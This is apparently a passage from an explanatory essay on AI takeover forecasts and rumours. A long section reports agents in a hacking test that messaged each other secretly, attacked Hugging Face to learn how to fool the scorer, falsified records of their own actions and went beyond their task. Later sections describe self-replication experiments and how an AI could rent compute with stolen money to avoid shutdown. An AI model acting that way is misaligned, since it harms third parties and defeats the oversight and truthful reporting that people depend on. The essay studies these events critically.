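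They gave about 40% probability to a version in which growth keeps accelerating. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is therefore:

total months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

The total approaches 45 months as *n* grows but never reaches it, so the horizon becomes infinite at 45 months, whatever its starting value. Sixteen doublings take about 37 months and turn 15 minutes into roughly eight years of full-time work. If the starting horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead, the AI would need 36 more doublings to reach the same horizon, which would add only about eight months. A Reddit user tried this starting value in the full model, and the most likely date for a superhuman programmer was still the middle of 2026.

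As titotal acknowledges, a curve can be useful for a few years even if it eventually becomes absurd, but the forecasters still needed a good reason for choosing this one. One reason they gave was that the difference in difficulty between one-month and two-month tasks seems smaller than the difference between one-day and two-day tasks. In reply, titotal argues that AI systems learn from examples, and that there are far fewer examples of long projects. Titotal also objects that the original model treated the 10% figure as certain, although the result depends heavily on it.

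The forecasters also took the shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it as a sign of faster progress. But a shrinking delay makes release dates overstate the pace of progress. If a company releases one model seven months after finishing it and the next after one month, the release dates are six months closer together than the completion dates. Lifland agreed to remove the argument. In June 2025 he also updated the forecasting model to allow for uncertainty in the 10% figure.

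Other readers disagreed about how much the critique weakened the forecast. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a blogger accepted much of it but had already found the accelerating curve suspicious and set that curve's probability to about zero when running the code. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, welcomed the substance but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. The forecasters argued in their defence that publishing even a flawed model lets other people find its faults.

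That defence is fair, since the critique depended on the published code. But most readers would never run the code, and the charts could only make the story seem more authoritative to them. In July 2025 the team reported changes that moved the model's median date back by a year and a half. It released a new model in December and admitted that it had drawn one curve on the original website incorrectly.

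### Grading the predictions

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the team's forecasts with what had happened and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the story's progress would take about 18 months.

| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
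| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The team graded its own work, which is a reason for caution, although anyone can repeat most of the comparisons. Averaging all the individual predictions would have given 75%, but nearly half of them concerned computing power, so the team averaged by category instead, which gave a lower score. METR's measurements had advanced at 66% of the pace on the original chart but at 104% of the pace on a corrected one, so the correction improved the team's result. The team published both figures.

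One AI 2027 author later told Second Thoughts, a website that had done its own check, that revenue had moved even further ahead of the forecast. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic predicts instead that by the end of that year AI will still not be improving itself in any meaningful way, and that nothing particularly scary will have happened.

Kokotajlo and colleagues signed their forecast, gave dates and amounts that readers could check, and left the failed predictions public. A leak narrative, such as the story of the scientists killed in Japan, offers no comparable predictions to check, and an unnamed insider can't publish a list of mistakes.

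But their record so far is mostly about business and computing, not takeover. A correct revenue forecast is very little evidence that a system like Agent-4 would plot against its makers. One reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned "until something goes properly wrong". Tests can provide some evidence before then if the model doesn't recognise them as tests.

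### Is general AI itself a conspiracy theory?

In an October 2025 article, reposted as *Are you feeling it?*, Heaven argues that the belief that artificial general intelligence is coming is "a lot like" a conspiracy theory. The belief doesn't involve a secret plot, however.

Heaven observes that believers keep moving the date. For example, *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, and judges it mostly false. Kokotajlo and Lifland also pushed their dates back during 2025. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

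A forecaster should change a date when the evidence changes, though. The AI forecasters kept their original text online, marked the corrections and explained what had changed their minds, whereas people who retold the Beast rumour dropped its failed dates. Heaven's complaint would be much stronger if the forecasters' dates kept slipping by a year every year, regardless of the measurements.

He also sees a search for hidden truth, which a few people grasp before everyone else. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*, Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, used to lead colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!" HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) repeats a quote from Heaven's article in which the anthropologist Jeremy Cohen finds "forms of magical thinking" in popular ideas about such machines. These are fair descriptions of how some people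 talk, but chanting is irrelevant to whether the prediction is true, and forecasters who publish their data and code are not asking anyone to accept their claims on faith.

The most serious charge is that nobody could prove the belief wrong. Tech Policy Press shows how much definitions of general AI vary. OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work, while the company's agreement with Microsoft reportedly used $100 billion in profit as the test. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no one-sentence definition. If believers can choose the definition afterwards, they can always say that general AI has arrived or that it is still coming.

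Precise definitions remove much of this problem. The programmer Victor Taelin said he was willing to bet up to $100,000 that a system he was developing would reach general AI by the end of 2025. He defined general AI as the ability to prove theorems in a particular kind of software as competently as he could. The system didn't reach it, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks his forecast false. *AI 2027* defines its milestones by the work a system can do and gives a month for each. Waiting still can't refute the claim that general AI will arrive someday, which is a good reason to give it less attention than claims with dates.

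In the race ending, Agent-5 makes sure that evidence of its disloyalty never appears, so the people who suspect it sound like conspiracy theorists. That is possible in the story, but anyone who reasoned this way about a real system could treat a passed safety test as proof that the system is deceptive. The earlier chapters offer a better model, because the researchers find specific signs of sabotage by Agent-4 and argue about what they mean.

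Heaven adds that belief in general AI serves the financial interests of technology companies and draws money away from more tangible problems. That belief could help a company raise money, and investors should take this into account when its chief executive predicts when general AI will arrive. But a financial motive doesn't make the forecast false, and it is a poor explanation for *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain misleads the public and helps to bring about human extinction. Some politicians have gone further and alleged a plot behind the warnings, a claim that requires evidence of plotters as well as a motive.

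## The AI agent break-ins of 2026, the rumours and the charge of a hoax

The most prominent allegations of a plot came in September 2026, two months after AI agents really did break into a company's computers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when hundreds of its agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By mid-September, a former presidential candidate had told television viewers that the agents had planted self-replicating code across the internet, and President Donald Trump had called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

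Unlike the story of the killings in Japan, this one has a named victim and records from several parties. In July, Hugging Face published an account based on its own systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's findings, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' messages and written reasoning.

### The attack on Hugging Face

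The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

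Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company has since released, accounted for roughly 5% of it, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

The agents' unauthorised messages had begun on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a file it couldn't find. People at OpenAI noticed something wrong several times before the attack.

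| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged notes and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this, but the managers who handled the July alarm did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | Used a message board during an ExploitGym run | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared server until it failed | OpenAI repaired the server, which also wiped the message board |
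| 8 July | Built a new message board | No reported response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers | A security alarm led OpenAI to investigate |

Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had failed to act on these signs. Even after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI did not suspect its own agents. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials they had found. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised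 it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials.

### What the agents were after

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. METR's investigation later found, however, that within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Judging by the agents' written reasoning, their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

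OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. OpenAI still describes the search for solutions online as a main cause of the incident, but it agrees that in many cases agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right answer.

The agents were unusually persistent partly because some of their tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that gave up would have failed the test, even if giving up was the right thing to do. OpenAI now says it is rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

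Some agents read the message board, called the attack unethical and left. Others recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task and continued anyway. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as permission. Some agents ended their own runs early to gather information for the rest. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, but the agents did not act as a single coordinated mind and sometimes blocked each other's work.

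The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. They succeeded in more than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined, though every case the investigators found was a small test that was easy to spot. Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, because their target was the automatic scorer. Yet *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, described the summer's hacks as showing that AI agents "can conspire to deceive humans". The difference matters for understanding what the agents were trying to do, but it matters less for safety, since people would read the same falsified records.

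METR's account has limits. Its investigators and their Redwood colleague spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which METR describes as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and used about $400,000 worth on the investigation. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its editing decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right to the records wouldn't have to make this compromise.

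### "Rogue AI" or negligence

Some experts object to calling the agents "rogue". In Business Standard's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026), the Columbia University computer scientist Vishal Misra says the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in a test environment with extremely lax security. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the attack an example of negligence.

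Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, made the fullest case for this view in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026). She argues that OpenAI trained agents to hack and to cooperate, gave them an impossible task, failed to monitor them and then acted surprised. She says technology can get out of control without being intelligent, as the Chernobyl nuclear reactor did.

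OpenAI's own findings support much of this. The company already had software that checks agents' written reasoning for misconduct, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, it found that adding the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to compromise computer systems.

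Khlaaf is less convincing when she says that OpenAI set an impossible task "just to see what happens". METR found that ExploitGym's designers included impossible tasks by accident, because it can be hard to tell in advance whether a weakness can be exploited.

Misra's phrase also needs some care. OpenAI did train agents to cooperate on shared tasks and gave them tools to do so. But it did not intend agents with separate tasks to communicate, and it found that they did so increasingly often during one of the training runs that produced the research model. This unintended communication is a form of misalignment, whether or not the system has a will of its own.

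The two explanations are therefore compatible, since poor security explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face and misalignment explains why they tried. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents. If OpenAI told them to keep going whatever happened, Misra's account would look stronger, and the attack would resemble the laboratory tests in which researchers told a model to pursue its goal at all costs.

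### Which predictions the attack supports

The attack is strong evidence that reward hacking can persist in capable systems and harm people who have nothing to do with the test. Earlier examples, such as the agent with a bucket over its head, could easily seem trivial. Khlaaf notes that Anthropic has had similar incidents, so the problem isn't confined to one company.

Some evidence also supports instrumental convergence. OpenAI found that agents with different tasks sought the same things, such as credentials, information and access to more computers. Some did so for the group's benefit when their own task didn't require it. Since the test was about hacking, this could partly reflect what OpenAI had trained them to do. A better example comes from 8 May, when an agent assigned to complete a spreadsheet couldn't open some of the files it needed and tried to break into a server to reach them.

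The agents that ended their own runs early are harder to explain with a story about machines that want to survive. Their behaviour fits Russell's example of the coffee robot quite well, because a robot that stays on only to fetch coffee should switch itself off if that gets the coffee fetched.

None of this shows that AI systems generally want to rule people. The agents pursued a test score, and many never joined the attack. OpenAI regained control by ending the test runs, so the incident doesn't meet Bengio and colleagues' strict definition of loss of control, although it probably meets the European Union's broader one.

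Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation, drew a much more alarming conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She presented this as her personal opinion, not a finding of the investigation. She compared the incident with cheating from six months earlier, which typically involved a single agent editing a test or opening a file of answers.

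Some readers thought she was predicting a takeover within six months, so she clarified that she expects agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company by then. The agents might then bring newer models into the operation and weaken the software meant to detect it. As the company handed more work to AI, the agents could eventually control the company, and governments and armies might by then depend on the same systems.

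Nobody has a scale for measuring 50% of the way to a takeover, and the hardest steps to assess are the later ones, which require people to keep giving AI more authority without discovering the operation. But Cotra names an early step with an approximate date, and auditors could look for it inside a company long before anything resembling a takeover.

### Andrew Yang's self-replicating code

On 16 September, the former Democratic presidential candidate Andrew Yang made a new claim about the escaped agents in an interview with the business channel CNBC. Comic Sands' *Andrew Yang Alleges Alarming Reason AI CEOs Actually Agreed To Slowdown* quotes him at length. Yang said he had met the head of an AI laboratory the day before, who believed that the agents had planted self-replicating code "all over the internet" and that any new agent that found it would start copying itself. Yang said companies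 would have to build artificial internets to train their models, and that this was why they wanted a slowdown.

This is a leak narrative. Yang didn't name the laboratory head, who, by Yang's account, believed this had happened but didn't claim to have seen the code. The story should be easy to test, because if the code were everywhere on the public internet, somebody could publish a link to it.

It's also unclear what the code would be. The agents cannot have put copies of themselves into forum posts, because models of this kind are far too big. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and running it would require at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. OpenAI's research model may be larger or smaller than this, but it would still not fit in a forum post.

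The agents could in principle have released a computer worm, an ordinary program that copies itself from machine to machine. A worm can be very small, but each copy would be another worm, not another AI agent.

Yang's description best fits a third possibility, written instructions that influence any agent that reads them, like the prompt injections on Moltbook. This version has some basis in fact. The agent that obeyed the "GO" message changed its behaviour because of something another agent wrote. Cotra reports that agents also left messages in at least two places on the open internet during the attack, and OpenAI disclosed that agents in a separate incident had used a public wiki as a message board.

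An agent that read a text telling it to make a million copies of itself would still need permission to start new agents and enough computers to run them. If it used its developer's computers, the developer could shut the copies down. To escape that control, it would have to rent or break into other machines powerful enough to run the model.

The technology site Gadget Review, which Comic Sands quotes, found nothing in the public record to support Yang's claim, and nobody seems to have produced an example of the code since. His explanation of the slowdown is no better supported, because it rests on an unnamed person's belief. OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August and said it was using the time to improve security, though it might also have had reasons it didn't disclose.

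### When the debunking is wrong too

The conservative website Townhall (2026) called the story "wildly untrue". It was right that a model doesn't start reproducing because somebody posts the right words on a forum. But it also claimed that models lack the freedom to obtain access, permissions and credentials, or to run themselves on outside systems. In July, OpenAI's agents had already found 14 sets of Hugging Face users' credentials and gained administrator-level access to some of the company's computers. They had not moved their own model there, but they had obtained most of the access that Townhall ruled out.

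Townhall also listed human oversight among the protections that prevent such things. OpenAI had human oversight on 27 June, but the staff who looked at the alarm allowed the run to continue.

Its practical test was also weak. Somebody on X had posted an instruction telling any AI that read it to copy itself by any means necessary, and Townhall reported that nothing happened. The instruction could work only if an agent with suitable tools and poor safeguards read it, and neither the person who posted it nor Townhall could know whether one had. A fair test would give the instruction to many agents with known tools and safeguards and count how many obeyed.

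### Anthropic's tests in October

On 12 October, Anthropic published experiments on whether AI could spread through household devices. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan website, says researchers linked 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran Google's Gemma model across them. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes.

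The researchers also tested whether a model could complete every step of spreading across a network: finding a device, getting in, installing an AI system there and repeating the process. Of the open-weight models they tested, whose weights anyone can download, only GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai managed it. It reached all eight target devices in four of five attempts.

Two details make this less dramatic. The researchers had made breaking in very easy, so Anthropic called the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 was also much too big for a television box, so it ran on a separate server and installed a small, weaker model, a version of Meta's Llama, on each target instead of copying itself.

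Small models can fit on cheap devices but are worse at spreading. 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*, a Bulgarian report on the same experiments, says that the small model Qwen3.5-9B could set up an AI system on eight of nine kinds of hardware. Its name indicates about nine billion weights, which take up nine gigabytes at one byte each, less than a hundredth of what a trillion would need. But small models made mistakes when they attempted the whole cycle. When new copies received records of what earlier ones had tried, their success on the tasks rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, so a spreading system might improve as it went.

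Anthropic said that fully autonomous self-replicating AI did not yet exist, but predicted that small models could match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026. The experiments therefore make Yang's story more plausible as a future danger, but they provide no evidence that OpenAI's agents planted anything in July. They also suggest that investigators should look for infected devices rather than suspicious forum posts.

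### Amodei's warning about a swarm

Four days before Yang's interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. According to ABC News, he worried that within 6–12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could be "capable of taking over the entire internet". He wrote that without the necessary guardrails, the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

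Amodei's warning is a technical risk argument in that he signed it, based it on a documented attack and gave a time frame. But it's hard to tell what would count as taking over the entire internet, which has billions of machines with many different owners. A group of agents could do enormous damage without controlling most of those machines. In 2024, a faulty update from a single security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world, because so many organisations depended on the same supplier.

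John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that an AI takeover of the internet was unlikely anytime soon because the most capable models need huge data centres and so have few places to escape to. He would find the fear more realistic given evidence that such a model could replicate itself on other systems. Anthropic's October experiments, three weeks later, only partly met that condition because the capable model stayed on its server.

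Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, described how an AI system could get around the shortage of data centres. It could rent computing power from a cloud company with stolen money or Bitcoin, or run at the expense of a customer who didn't notice. Its developer could then no longer switch it off. The cloud company still could if it realised what was running on its machines, so the system would have to stay hidden.

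A year without such a takeover would not prove Amodei wrong, since he said only that a swarm could be capable of one. To check his claim, researchers would have to test whether agents can break into well-defended systems and keep running after their developer tries to shut them down.

### Trump's "hoax" and "SICK conspiracy"

Trump responded to the calls for regulation in a series of posts on 14 September. ABC News reports that he called AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX" and said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump compared the warnings to the Russia investigation and his impeachments, which he also calls hoaxes, and accused Democrats of encouraging the panic. The same day, Trump phoned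 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a live interview and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

Trump may turn out to be right that the robots won't take over. But "hoax" implies that the people giving the warnings are lying, and the event behind many of those warnings was real. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Staging it would have required Hugging Face and the outside investigators to take part in the deception.

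Writing in The Skeptic in November, Benjamin Dow discussed the posts as an example of conspiratorial language used to dismiss serious questions. Trump offered no evidence of a hidden effort to help China. A slowdown in the United States might well benefit China, but that would not show that China had secretly arranged it.

Trump also asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The answer doesn't necessarily support his charge. If the regulation would bankrupt them, their support for it would be evidence that they believe the danger is real. They might instead expect the rules to do them little harm, or to harm their competitors more.

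### Who gains from the alarm

Some of Trump's allies had already suggested an organised campaign. Basu reports that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had blamed warnings about AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. In September, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the outcry was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected to the election season and to the threat that open-source AI poses to the big companies.

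Welborn (2026), in *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*, shared an editorial by the website Issues & Insights that made the argument in its simplest form. The editorial said anyone in public relations knows there are "no accidents", so a sudden panic about AI "can't be organic". This is the assumption Popper criticised, that somebody must have intended whatever happens. The panic also looks less sudden in light of the editorial's own examples, which include the industry's statement on extinction from three years earlier, a warning from Stephen Hawking twelve years earlier, and the 1965 novel *Dune*.

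People also had an obvious reason to worry in September. The reports on the Hugging Face attack had come out on 26 August. A former Anthropic researcher then posted that AI would end humanity, and Amodei published his essay. People can respond to the same news without a plan, and Altman agreed with Amodei publicly, though companies and campaigners do plan publicity and some may have coordinated.

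A more modest version of the charge is that AI companies may benefit from fear, whether or not they planned it. Talk of dangerous models advertises their power. Regulation can also favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and safety tests that small competitors can't.

Khlaaf gives the best reasons to take this seriously. She argues that the "rogue" label shifts blame from OpenAI to its models and makes them sound extremely powerful. OpenAI also signed a public letter warning that AI-enabled attacks would soon threaten hospitals and water systems. Because the company offers AI for defence against such attacks, Khlaaf believes it is selling a solution to a problem it created. She says an operation like the one in July costs millions of dollars in computing, so few others could mount it. OpenAI replies in effect that other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon be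 about as capable.

Anthropic has interests too. Quartz wrote that an earlier essay by Amodei read partly as "a positioning statement" for his company. Freedom Bunker noticed that a Chinese model was singled out as a possible threat in the October experiments, while Anthropic was accusing two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba, of copying from its model, Claude. It concluded that Anthropic was building a case for restricting open models without having to call for a ban. Anthropic says it has never advocated banning open-weight models, and that it wants mandatory safety tests and limits on chip exports to China.

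These are good reasons to check the companies' claims, but they don't show that the claims are false. OpenAI's report on the attack made the company look careless, and the company says the pause in training and the new security work have caused significant costs and delays. Those costs make a simple marketing stunt less likely, though they don't prove that OpenAI's warnings are sincere, since a company could accept them to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits. The people who dismiss the danger also have interests. Huang considers the risks overblown, and his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that a slowdown would affect.

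An internal memo setting out a plan to exaggerate a danger would support the charge of orchestration. A company's support for rules that clearly hurt its own business more than its competitors' would count against the charge. The charge becomes impossible to refute if those who make it treat a release as evidence of greed, a pause as publicity and the absence of a memo as evidence that the plotters were careful.

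Doubts about a particular warning are easier to settle. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so a laboratory with no stake in Anthropic's success can download it, repeat the October test with realistic defences and publish how many devices the model reaches.

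## Why takeover stories spread

A frightening story about AI can spread without a campaign behind it, because people don't repeat stories only for their truth. Psychologists and folklorists have tested several explanations for why people repeat some stories and not others. They mostly used stories about other subjects, such as rats in soft drinks, so the results may not all apply to AI.

### Emotion

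In *Emotional Selection in Memes*, Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001) proposed that people prefer to retell stories that produce a strong emotion most listeners share, whether or not the stories are true. They called this emotional selection and tested it with urban legends that cause disgust.

In their first study, 63 students at Duke University rated 112 legends. The students were more willing to pass on the more disgusting ones, after the researchers controlled for how plausible, interesting and well told each legend was. They were also more willing to pass on plausible legends, but a moral lesson or practical information made no difference.

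To find out whether disgust itself was responsible, the researchers wrote three versions of each of 12 legends and gave them to 42 students. In one legend, a man buys a drink with a dead rat in it. In the mildest version he notices the smell and doesn't drink, in the middle one he swallows the liquid, and in the worst he also swallows pieces of the rat. On a seven-point scale, students rated their willingness to pass on the worst versions 0.71 points higher than the mildest, while the middle versions scored no higher than the mildest. Students also found the worst versions the least plausible.

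People may not repeat the stories they say they would, so Heath and colleagues also counted how many of ten urban-legend websites carried each of 76 legends. Each additional disgusting element raised a legend's chance of appearing on another site by about 20%.

AI takeover stories usually rely on fear, which these studies did not test. Heath and colleagues expected similar results for fear and anger, but their evidence was anecdotal. For example, during the 1943 Detroit race riots, a rumour spread that someone had attacked a white woman on a bridge. In later versions, the attacker had killed her and thrown her baby into the river. A German version of the story about the robots in Japan similarly replaced the malfunction with revenge. Other versions changed only the date or the country, so emotion doesn't explain every change.

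Emotion is one of five features that help stories spread, according to a review by Stubbersfield, Flynn and Tehrani (2017). Another is a small breach of ordinary expectations, such as an object with one ability that objects don't normally have. A robot that repairs itself fits this description and is also frightening, so it is hard to tell which feature helped the story spread.

Eriksson and Coultas point out in *Corpses, maggots, poodles and rats* that a story can gain an advantage when people choose to hear it, when they remember it, or when they pass it on. Heath's experiments measured only students' willingness to pass stories on. A headline about an AI that blackmailed an engineer has its effect at the first stage, when a reader decides whether to click.

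### The speed of false news

In 2018, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral published a much larger study in *Science*. They traced about 126,000 cascades (chains of retweets that began with a single post) on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. All the posts made claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated.

People were about 70% more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one, and true claims took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The difference remained when the researchers removed automated accounts, so bots can't have been the main reason. False claims also differed more from what users had recently seen, and replies to them expressed more surprise, fear and disgust. This suggests that novelty and emotion helped false claims spread, but the researchers did not vary either in an experiment.

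The results don't show that false news spreads faster than news in general, because most accurate reporting is too routine for anyone to fact-check. Vosoughi and his co-authors tried to address this with a second sample of posts that fact-checkers had not selected, and found a similar pattern.

In 2021, Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the Twitter data and found that most of the differences in speed and shape disappeared when they compared true and false cascades of the same size. False claims still produced larger cascades, which would happen if each person who saw one was slightly more likely to share it. A small difference in sharing can grow large over many rounds. If 100 people see a post in the first round and each round reaches 10% more people than the last, the tenth round reaches about 236 people. At 20%, it reaches about 516.

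The story of Facebook's negotiating bots is a good example of why takeover stories spread. The accurate account, in which researchers adjusted a training method, was public for weeks before the alarming headlines, but readers had little reason to share it.

### The needs for understanding, security and belonging

Believing a story can also meet a psychological need. The psychologist Karen Douglas and her colleagues proposed that people turn to conspiracy theories when they lack understanding, security or a sense of belonging. Dow argues in The Skeptic that AI tends to activate all three needs. Nobody can say how fast the technology will advance or which jobs it will change, and the people who build the most advanced systems disagree sharply about what comes next.

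The rumour about the computer in Brussels could have met all three needs for the Greek and Russian believers who repeated it. It gave them an explanation of why governments wanted new cards and numbers, a way to protect themselves, and a cause to share with others who refused the cards.

Scientific American's *People Drawn to Conspiracy Theories Share a Cluster of Psychological Features* describes a Dutch experiment on the need for control. Students wrote about a time they had felt powerless, a time they had felt in control, or what they had eaten for dinner. The researchers then asked them about a troubled new subway line in Amsterdam. Students who had written about being in control were less likely than either other group to suspect plots, such as theft by the city council. Feeling in control therefore seems to reduce suspicion, though this result alone doesn't show that feeling powerless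 increases it.

Researchers writing about their own work in the NZ Herald linked conspiracy beliefs to four needs: control, belonging, self-esteem and meaning in life. Whether the unmet need or the belief comes first is harder to establish, because believing in hidden enemies could itself make someone feel powerless or alone. PsyPost's *Chronic unmet psychological needs are linked to stronger conspiracy beliefs* describes a study that followed people over several years to address this question. Its main result concerns needs that stay unmet for a long time, so it isn't evidence that a brief period of unmet need leads to conspiracy beliefs.

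CREST's *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories* finds no evidence that conspiracy beliefs meet the needs that attract people to them. It reports that the beliefs make people feel less secure, which can make further theories more appealing.

### Hidden intentions and large causes

People also look for intentions behind events that could be accidents. Panchenko cites an example from the anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard, who studied the Azande of Central Africa. When a granary collapsed on people sitting in its shade, the Azande knew that termites had eaten the supports and that the people had wanted to escape the heat. They used witchcraft to explain why the granary fell while those people were under it. A conspiracy theory can explain events in the same way, since it treats nothing as a coincidence.

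Feeling threatened may strengthen this tendency. *Why existential threats increase conspiracy beliefs*, by Mao, Zeng and colleagues, reports an experiment about monkeypox with 199 people in China. Participants who felt more threatened tended to believe more strongly in plots by outsiders, and a readiness to see deliberate action behind events statistically accounted for the link.

People may also expect a large event to have a large cause. According to American University, 54% of Americans believe that Lee Harvey Oswald did not act alone when he killed President Kennedy. In a 1979 study, the psychologists Clark McCauley and Susan Jacques found that students thought a conspiracy more likely if a gunman had killed a president than if he had missed. They pointed out that this could be sensible, because a group might be more likely to succeed than one person.

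Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI was a major event with a rather dull explanation, a loss of trust between him and the board. A discovery that threatened humanity seemed a more fitting cause. The board also said almost nothing, so people had to guess, and it was reasonable to suspect that the company was hiding something.

### What a legend means and why people repeat it

Panchenko describes two ways to study a legend. One, which he calls semiotic, is to look for its meaning. The other, which he calls memetic, is to treat the legend as having no fixed meaning and study what makes it easy to remember and pass on. "Memetic" comes from "meme", Richard Dawkins's word for a unit of culture that people copy from one another.

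Panchenko connects the computer in the Beast rumour with fears of becoming anonymous, losing social status and losing control over one's own body. This symbolic reading helps explain why the plot involved a computer and a mark on the skin at a time when banks and shops were starting to identify people by number. It explains less well how the same story could serve both American supporters of Israel and Russian antisemites.

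The memetic approach explains this better. A secret computer that numbers everybody is easy to picture and frightening no matter who owns it, so people could retell the story with the same computer and a different enemy. Panchenko favours this approach and cites Heath's work in support.

But the approach becomes circular if the only evidence that a story is easy to pass on is that people passed it on. Heath and colleagues avoided this by listing the disgusting elements in each legend before they looked at how widely it had spread. Nobody seems to have done the same for stories about secret computers, using a sample that includes forgotten ones.

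Panchenko also uses the historian Barbara Rosenwein's idea of emotional communities, groups whose members value and expect the same feelings, to explain why particular groups adopted the story. The Beast appealed to people who already feared surveillance and distrusted science and public institutions. The two approaches work best together because what a story means to a group affects whether its members find it frightening enough to repeat.

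### Who believes conspiracy theories about AI

Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, asked 300 Americans how much they agreed with ten statements about AI plots, on a scale from 1 to 7. Half of the statements described plots by people, such as governments using AI to monitor everyone, and the other half described plots by AI itself. The average answer was 3.2, which leans slightly toward disagreement.

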